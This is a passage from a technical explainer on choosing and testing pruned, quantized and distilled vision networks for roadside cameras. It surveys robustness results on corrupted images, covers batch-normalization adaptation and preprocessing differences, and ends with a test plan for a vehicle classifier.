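With two networks, choosing the right one raises accuracy by one point over averaging both. Selection hardly changes the accuracy of a six-network set, but it halves the computation because only three networks run. The six networks also reached 96.8% on clean images. A similar set for CIFAR-100 reached 80.6% on clean images and 71.3% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 77.5% and 66.1% for the dense network with AugMix. The CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C results were records in 2021 and don't indicate the best current results.

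Averaging several networks usually improves dense networks too, and *A Winning Hand* doesn't include a dense ensemble, so its results don't show that sparse networks benefit more from being combined. The advantage of combining sparse networks is that they need less storage. Six dense WideResNet-18s would take up more than a gigabyte.

Edge-popup networks, whose weights need only one bit each, can make the ensemble much smaller. Six such ResNet-18s at 95% sparsity reach 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, slightly more than the dense network with AugMix (89.2%). Together they would take up nearly 3 MB, including a rough allowance for recording the positions of the remaining weights, compared with 45 MB for the dense network.

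On a chip that can't skip zeros, running three sparse networks takes about three times as much computation as running the dense one. The system also needs a batch of images with similar corruption. A roadside camera that records ten frames per second would collect 100 in ten seconds, and fog rarely forms or clears that quickly. But if a lorry's headlights briefly dazzled the camera, the average over the batch would hardly change.

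### Adapting the network after deployment

An engineer can also adjust a network once the camera is in use, without labelling any new images. One simple way is to update the means and variances in the batch normalization layers, which normally stay fixed after training. The procedure needs no backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that calculates gradients:

1. Run a batch of recent frames through the network.
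2. In each batch normalization layer, calculate the current mean $\hat{\mu}$ and variance $\hat{v}$ of every channel.
3. Blend them with the stored values, using a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mu' = (1-\lambda)\mu + \lambda\hat{\mu}, \qquad v' = (1-\lambda)v + \lambda\hat{v}.$$

4. Use the blended values for the next frames, and repeat.

In the earlier example, fog lowered a channel's mean from 2 to 1 and left about 2% of its values nonzero, compared with half on clear images. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the stored mean becomes 1.5, and about 16% of the values are nonzero. With $\lambda = 1$, half are nonzero, as on clear images.

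In a quantized network, this is less straightforward because engineers usually merge batch normalization into the neighbouring layer's weights before deployment. The layer then outputs the normalized value $y$ directly. On clear images, each channel of $y$ has a mean of $\beta$ and a standard deviation of $|\gamma|$, the constants learned in training. If the current batch has a mean of $m_y$ and a standard deviation of $s_y$, the device can restore the original ones with

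$$y' = \beta + |\gamma|\,\frac{y - m_y}{s_y}.$$

The correction takes one multiplication and one addition per value and leaves the stored integer weights unchanged. The device should apply it before rounding $y$ to a few bits, because rounding may erase the small differences that remain in fog.

Such a correction could help a 4-bit network more than a full-precision one. It would restore the channels that fog had silenced in both networks, but it would also spread the 4-bit network's activations over more of its 16 levels. This follows from the arithmetic, but none of the compression experiments described so far tests it. Testing it would require applying the same correction to a full-precision network and its quantized version, then comparing the gains on foggy images.

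Other adaptation methods change the weights, for example to make the network's predictions on new images more confident. Methods that use gradients for this are harder to run on a small device because they must keep every layer's activations in memory for the backward pass and, like QAT, need a way to pass gradients through the rounding steps. Updating means and variances avoids both problems, but it doesn't help most vision transformers, which normalize each image separately and store no averages from training.

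Adaptation can also make a network worse. If 30 consecutive frames show the same queue of trucks, the new averages reflect the trucks as well as the weather, and the correction may remove some of the signal that distinguishes a truck from a car. Using a small $\lambda$ and frames spread over several minutes reduces this risk but also slows the network's response when fog arrives.

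## How should a compressed model for a camera in the field be chosen and tested?

For most cameras, it seems safest to lower a network's precision first, to 16 bits and then to 8, and to prune only if the network is still too large or too slow. The final test should run the exported file on the camera's own chip, using images with the kinds of damage the camera will cause. Some of the evidence for this comes from tests closer to real use than ImageNet-C, including tests of object detection in street scenes, photographs from unfamiliar cameras, and changes in the software that prepares each image.

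### Pruned detectors on street scenes

A roadside camera may need a detector, which names each object and draws a box around it. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), given here on a scale from 0 to 100. It is higher when a detector finds more of the objects or draws fewer wrong boxes, and it is averaged over the classes.

Cygert and Czyżewski (2021), in *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*, used gradual magnitude pruning on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. They tested it on Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 street scenes taken mostly in Germany, in daylight and good weather. They trained every detector five times and applied the common corruptions at medium severity. They then repeated the experiment with random colour changes, greyscale, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise applied to the training images.

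| Detector | Ordinary training: clean | Blur | Varied training: clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 35.2 | 4.9 | 36.7 | 19.4 | 12.6 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| 30% of filters removed | 35.2 | 3.7 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| 50% of filters removed | 33.7 | 2.7 | 35.2 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| 70% of filters removed | 33.0 | 2.3 | 32.4 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 23.2 |
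| 80% of weights removed | 33.8 | 4.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 12.5 | 25.5 | 25.6 |
| 95% of weights removed | 32.3 | 2.9 | 32.6 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 22.6 | 23.3 |

With ordinary training, removing 30% of the filters leaves the detector's score on clean images unchanged but lowers its score on blurred images by a quarter, so a test on clean images alone would miss the loss. The loss is only about one point, though, because even the unpruned detector finds very little in blurred images. On noisy images, every detector with ordinary training scores zero, so pruning cannot lower the score further.

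The effect of pruning on performance under noise is visible only in detectors trained on varied images. Removing 70% of their filters lowers the score by 9.1 points on noisy images, 4.3 on clean images and 1.3 on blurred images. Cygert and Czyżewski conclude that pruning greatly reduces performance on noisy images and only slightly reduces it on blurred ones, but the result for blur depends on the training. Without varied training images, the same pruning removes more than half of the detector's score on blurred images. The varied training included both Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, yet it protected the pruned detectors only against blur. This is consistent with the large losses on noisy images in pruned classifiers.

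Varied training also reduces the harm pruning does on weather corruptions. With ordinary training, removing half the filters lowers the weather score from 15.2 to 10.5, a drop three times as large as on clean images. With varied training, the score drops by 1.5 points on both weather and clean images. However, the weather group includes changes in brightness and contrast, which resemble the colour changes used in varied training, so the test isn't entirely on unfamiliar corruptions.

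The researchers also trained detectors on daytime images from EuroCity Persons, a set of street scenes from 12 countries, and tested them at night. Light pruning lowered scores by comparable amounts by day and at night, but removing 70% of the filters lowered them by 3.7 points by day and 5.2 at night, although the researchers describe the losses from pruning as comparable. With varied training, the drop was 3.8 points at both times. A detector with half its filters and varied training scored 39.3 at night, about the same as the unpruned detector with ordinary training (39.2).

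Pruning does not affect all vehicles equally. With varied training, removing 70% of the filters lowers the score for cars from 57.7 to 55.9 but for buses from 49.5 to 43.2, for trucks from 26.5 to 21.0 and for trains from 22.2 to 10.0. Cars are by far the most common of these in the training images. The researchers' remedy is to give rare classes more weight in the classification loss:

$$w_c = \sqrt{t / f_c},$$

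where $f_c$ is the share of training images that contain class $c$ and $t$ is a constant. If $t$ is 0.04, a class that appears in 1% of images gets a weight of 2, and one that appears in 64% gets a weight of 0.25. This raised the heavily pruned detector's score for trains to 18.4 and for buses to 47.8, at a cost of 0.4 points for cars. Overall, it added 1.9 points to that detector and only 0.7 to the unpruned one. These scores are for clean images, so it is unclear whether the weights also help rare vehicles in fog.

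### Quantized detectors and crowd counters

Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, applied 8-bit post-training quantization (PTQ) to five sizes of YOLO12, a family of fast detectors. They report how much of its own clean score each detector loses on damaged images. At every size, the 8-bit detector loses more of its score to noise than the 32-bit one, but it does not consistently lose more to blur.

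The table converts their results into the points of mAP that a user loses by switching from 32 to 8 bits.

| Detector size | 32-bit score, clean | Lost at 8 bits: clean | Light noise | Medium noise | Medium blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Small | 47.6 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Medium | 52.3 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Large | 53.5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
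| Extra-large | 55.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

Quantization lowers scores by an average of 4.6 points on clean images, 5.7 under light noise and 4.0 under medium noise. The extra sensitivity to noise is therefore small and inconsistent. The loss on clean images is the larger problem, especially for the smallest detectors, which are the most likely to run on a camera.

They also tried calibrating with a set of images, half of which were damaged. This made little difference to most of the detectors. The extra-large one's clean score fell from 52.0 to 50.3, while its score under light noise stayed at 45.5. Its relative drop under light noise therefore shrank from 12.5% to 9.6% only because the clean score was lower. Its score rose only under medium noise, by 2.2 points. An engineer who compared relative drops alone would have chosen a detector that was worse on clean images and no better under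 light noise.

The 16-bit versions matched the 32-bit scores almost exactly and ran slightly faster than the 8-bit versions at all five sizes. Compared with 16 bits, 8-bit quantization therefore saved memory but reduced accuracy and saved no time on the desktop graphics card in this study. Results may differ on other chips.

In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) measured the speed of 26 networks that count the people in an image. They used a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer of the kind that engineers install near cameras. The 8-bit versions ran at 0.72 to 2.26 times the speed of the 16-bit versions, and four of the 26 were slower. The slowdowns were associated with the time spent converting data between formats inside the network, and some also occurred where many operations had stayed at higher precision.

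In tests with 23 corruptions at three severities, going from 32 to 16 bits hardly changed the networks' robustness. Going to 8 bits changed it more, but in no consistent direction, and it altered which networks made the smallest errors on corrupted images. An engineer therefore can't pick the best 32-bit network and assume it will still be the best at 8 bits.

These figures come from counting and detection, so none transfers directly to a classifier. 8-bit networks may also have hidden weaknesses. *Recti-Q* (2026), a paper on robots, reports that quantized networks are less robust even where they keep their clean accuracy. It warns that unstable bounding boxes can disrupt movement prediction and path planning.

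### Pruned, distilled and quantized networks on unfamiliar photographs

Shen and colleagues compared all three compression methods, which few studies do. They trained ResNets on one of the three sources in Office-31 (product photographs, webcam images or SLR images) and tested them on the other two. This tests robustness to domain shift, a change in where the images come from. The sources also differ in their objects and camera angles, so the results don't measure robustness to common corruptions.

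The table compares networks that all have 11.2 million weights, the size of a ResNet-18. Accuracies are averages over the training sources.

| Starting network | Pruned: familiar source | Pruned: unfamiliar sources | Distilled: familiar source | Distilled: unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 89.7% | 62.6% | 93.0% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.3% | 61.8% | 93.2% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 90.9% | 51.0% | – | – |
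| ResNet-152 | 89.0% | 41.8% | 92.4% | 69.0% |

An ordinary ResNet-18 gets 91.0% on images from the familiar source and 68.8% on images from unfamiliar ones. The pruned ResNet-152 scores two points lower on familiar images but 27 points lower on unfamiliar ones, so testing only on familiar images would miss most of the difference between the two models.

The distilled networks are far more accurate than the pruned ones on unfamiliar images, but hardly better than the ordinary ResNet-18. In the case closest to the engineer's, where training used product photographs and testing used images from the two cameras, the distilled networks' average accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 62.9%, compared with 62.5% for the ResNet-18.

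The comparison may also be unfair to pruning. The students started from ImageNet weights, which the pruned networks may have lost in retraining. In that case, the losses in the table reflect training on a few thousand pictures more than missing filters.

Shen and colleagues recommend post-training quantization if a quarter of the original size is small enough. After training on product photographs, an 8-bit ResNet-50 takes up 23 MB and classifies about 72% of the camera images correctly. A 32-bit student distilled from a ResNet-50 takes up about 43 MB and classifies 58% correctly. Some of this difference may be chance, since the unquantized ResNet-50 scores 68.9% on webcam images in one part of the study and 72.5% in another. An engineer could also quantize the student, which would make it smaller than the 8-bit ResNet-50.

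Distilled networks also did much better than pruned ones under adversarial attack. Under strong attacks, a network distilled from a ResNet-50 averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 16.8% for a pruned network of the same size. But resistance to attacks poorly predicts accuracy on foggy or grainy images.

### The software between the camera and the network

Software decodes and resizes each image before the network receives it, and different programs produce slightly different pixels from the same file. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) introduced ImageNet-S, a test for these differences that varies the decoder and resizing method one at a time. Xiao and colleagues ran this kind of test on their quantized classifiers.

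Switching among three common decoders changed the accuracy of the ResNet-18s by less than 0.3 points. Resizing mattered much more. The table shows clean accuracy with the image libraries Pillow and OpenCV for models trained with LSQ, a quantization-aware training (QAT) method.

| Resizing method | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bilinear | 70.2% | 70.7% | 69.8% | 65.0% |
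| OpenCV, area | 70.7% | 70.7% | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| OpenCV, bilinear | 70.8% | 69.7% | 68.7% | 63.6% |
| OpenCV, cubic | 70.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 62.2% |
| Pillow, nearest | 69.2% | 66.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |

Switching from Pillow's bilinear resizing to OpenCV's cubic resizing lowers the 8-bit network's accuracy by 2.8 points, more than twice the drop that 8-bit quantization caused on corrupted images. Results can also differ between methods with the same name. The network's accuracy is 70.7% with Pillow's cubic resizing, compared with 68.0% with OpenCV's.

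The likely reason is that some methods average all the original pixels that a new pixel covers, while others use only a few of them. Shrinking the pixel row 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 8 to two pixels by averaging gives 2, 2. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each group of four, so it gives 0, 0 or 8, 8, depending on which it picks. Skipping pixels this way creates false detail. Pillow's bilinear method and OpenCV's area method both average, and they are the safest in the table for the quantized networks.

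Across all 14 settings, the accuracy of the quantized ResNet-18s varied three to four times as much as the full-precision network's. The extra training may have fitted the quantized networks to one resizing method, which would also explain why the full-precision network does best with a different one. Coarse rounding probably isn't the main cause, because the 8-bit networks vary nearly as much as the 2-bit ones. Whatever the cause, the engineer should use the same resizing code for training, calibration and the camera.

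*SysNoise* (2023) lists further differences to check, including converting colours between the RGB and YUV formats and whether a pooling layer, which shrinks feature maps, rounds its output size up or down.

### Four guidelines for pruning

Liebenwein and colleagues ended their study of pruned networks with four pieces of advice, and later evidence supports some of them better than others.

"Lost in Pruning" advises against pruning if unexpected changes in the images may occur. This seems too strict, because almost any outdoor camera can meet unexpected conditions, and the rule would exclude pruning for nearly all of them. Later tests on CIFAR-10-C found that many networks could lose 70–80% of their weights with little or no loss of corruption accuracy. A pruned network may also still be the most robust one that fits on the chip.

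If the engineer knows some of the changes in advance, the advice is to prune moderately. This fits the evidence well, but how much pruning counts as moderate depends on the network. Removing 80% of the weights was mild for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but removing 70% from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet doubled the loss on noise. The limit is lower still for filters, since removing 30% of them made the detector less accurate on blurred images.

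"Lost in Pruning" considers it safe to prune to the full extent if training covers every change that will occur. Its own results cast some doubt on this, because DenseNet22 could lose only about 20% of its filters even on corruptions it had been trained on. The street-scene detectors had been trained with Gaussian noise, yet removing 95% of their weights cut the score on noisy images by two-thirds and the score on clean images by only a ninth. Knowing the conditions in advance makes pruning safer, but the engineer still has to measure how much pruning each condition allows.

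Their last piece of advice, to retrain with varied images, has the most support. Such retraining raised the accuracy of pruned classifiers and detectors on corrupted images. But it helps unpruned networks about as much, its benefits for filter pruning are mixed, and training with noise alone can reduce accuracy on foggy images.

Liebenwein and colleagues also suggest keeping a held-out distribution, meaning whole kinds of image that are not used in training or pruning. This is a useful addition to the usual held-out test images, and the plan below includes it.

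### A test plan for the roadside camera

Suppose the engineer has a classifier that sorts vehicles into cars, trucks and buses, and needs a version that fits on the camera. The first step is to build several candidates from the same training images, with the same augmentation:

- the original network at 16 bits
- the original at 8 bits with PTQ, and with QAT if PTQ loses too much
- a pruned version, with whole filters removed if the chip can't skip zeros
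- a smaller dense network that runs at the same speed, trained with and without a teacher

The original 32-bit network is the reference for comparison, and an unpruned network with as much extra training as the pruned one is also worth testing.

The next step is to choose corruptions that match the camera. Hasan and Peng's list is a better starting point than ImageNet-C because it covers an image's path from the scene through the lens, sensor and encoder. Where possible, they set severity by a physical quantity, such as exposure or the encoder's compression setting. In their tests, the most damaging corruptions were blur on distant parts of the scene, clipped highlights, haze and Gaussian noise.

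| Condition | Corruption | How to set the severity |
|---|---|---|
| Dark evenings | Low light, random noise and fixed-pattern noise | Measure the noise in night frames of a plain surface |
| Passing traffic | Motion blur | Calculate it from speed and exposure time |
| Fog | Haze that thickens with distance | Use the visibility recorded near the site |
| Headlights | Clipped highlights and lens flare | Match real night frames |
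| A slow connection | H.264 video compression and lost data | Use the camera's own encoder settings |
| Dirt and raindrops | Lens contamination | Photograph a scene through a dirty cover |

A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 0.4 metres during an exposure of 1/50 of a second. If the car is 4 metres long and spans 100 pixels in the image, the motion blur is 10 pixels long.

The engineer should apply simulated damage in the order it occurs in the field, and before resizing the image. Shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height averages 16 pixels into one, which cuts independent noise to a quarter of its strength. Adding the same noise after resizing would therefore make it four times too strong. At least one kind of damage, such as dirt on the lens, should be kept out of training and model selection to test how the network performs on unfamiliar damage. Simulated damage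 only approximates real damage, so the test also needs some real, labelled frames from dark and foggy days.

All candidates should classify the same frames, because this makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that out of 2,000 frames, only the original network is right on 100 and only the compressed one is right on 60. The compressed network is worse by 40 frames, or 2 points. The standard error is about $\sqrt{100 + 60}/2000$, or 0.6 points, so the true loss in accuracy is probably between 0.8 and 3.2 points. This assumes the frames are independent, so each vehicle should appear only once.

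It accounts for chance in the choice of frames but not in training. To account for chance in training, the engineer should train each candidate three to five times, or repeat PTQ with different calibration images, and compare the averages to see which method is better. The camera will run only one of these networks, and that network needs its own final test on frames that weren't used to choose it.

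The results should be listed separately for each corruption, severity and vehicle class. If the camera records video, they should also include how often the label changes between neighbouring frames. The invented results below show why an overall average isn't enough. In this example, 80% of frames are clear, 17% are grainy and 3% are foggy.

| Network | Clear | Grainy | Foggy | Weighted average |
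|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 90.9% |
| 8-bit | 93.5% | 79.0% | 68.5% | 90.3% |
| Filters pruned | 94.0% | 74.0% | 68.0% | 89.8% |
| Small dense network | 92.0% | 77.0% | 67.0% | 88.7% |

A test on clear frames would favour the pruned network. The weighted average favours the 8-bit network by only half a point, although the two differ by five points on grainy frames. A limit on the loss in each condition makes the choice clearer. If the engineer sets it at two points, only the 8-bit network passes. It is best to set the limit before seeing the results.

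The last step is to export the chosen network and run it on the camera's chip, with the camera's own decoding and resizing. Exporting can cause failures, as it seems to have done when Da Silva and colleagues converted a ResNet-50 to integers. Even Hasan and Peng, who ran their networks on a Jetson, measured only speed and energy there. They measured accuracy on a server, although the software built a separate version of each network for the Jetson.

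To check the export, the engineer can save a few thousand frames, run them on both the desktop and the camera, and compare the labels. If the labels differ more than expected, the engineer can look for the cause by running the desktop version on the camera's resized images. If its labels now match the camera's, the fault is in decoding or resizing, and if they stay the same as before, the fault is in the exported network. The engineer also needs to measure speed, memory and energy use on the camera, preferably after an hour in its closed housing on a warm day, because many chips slow down when they get hot.
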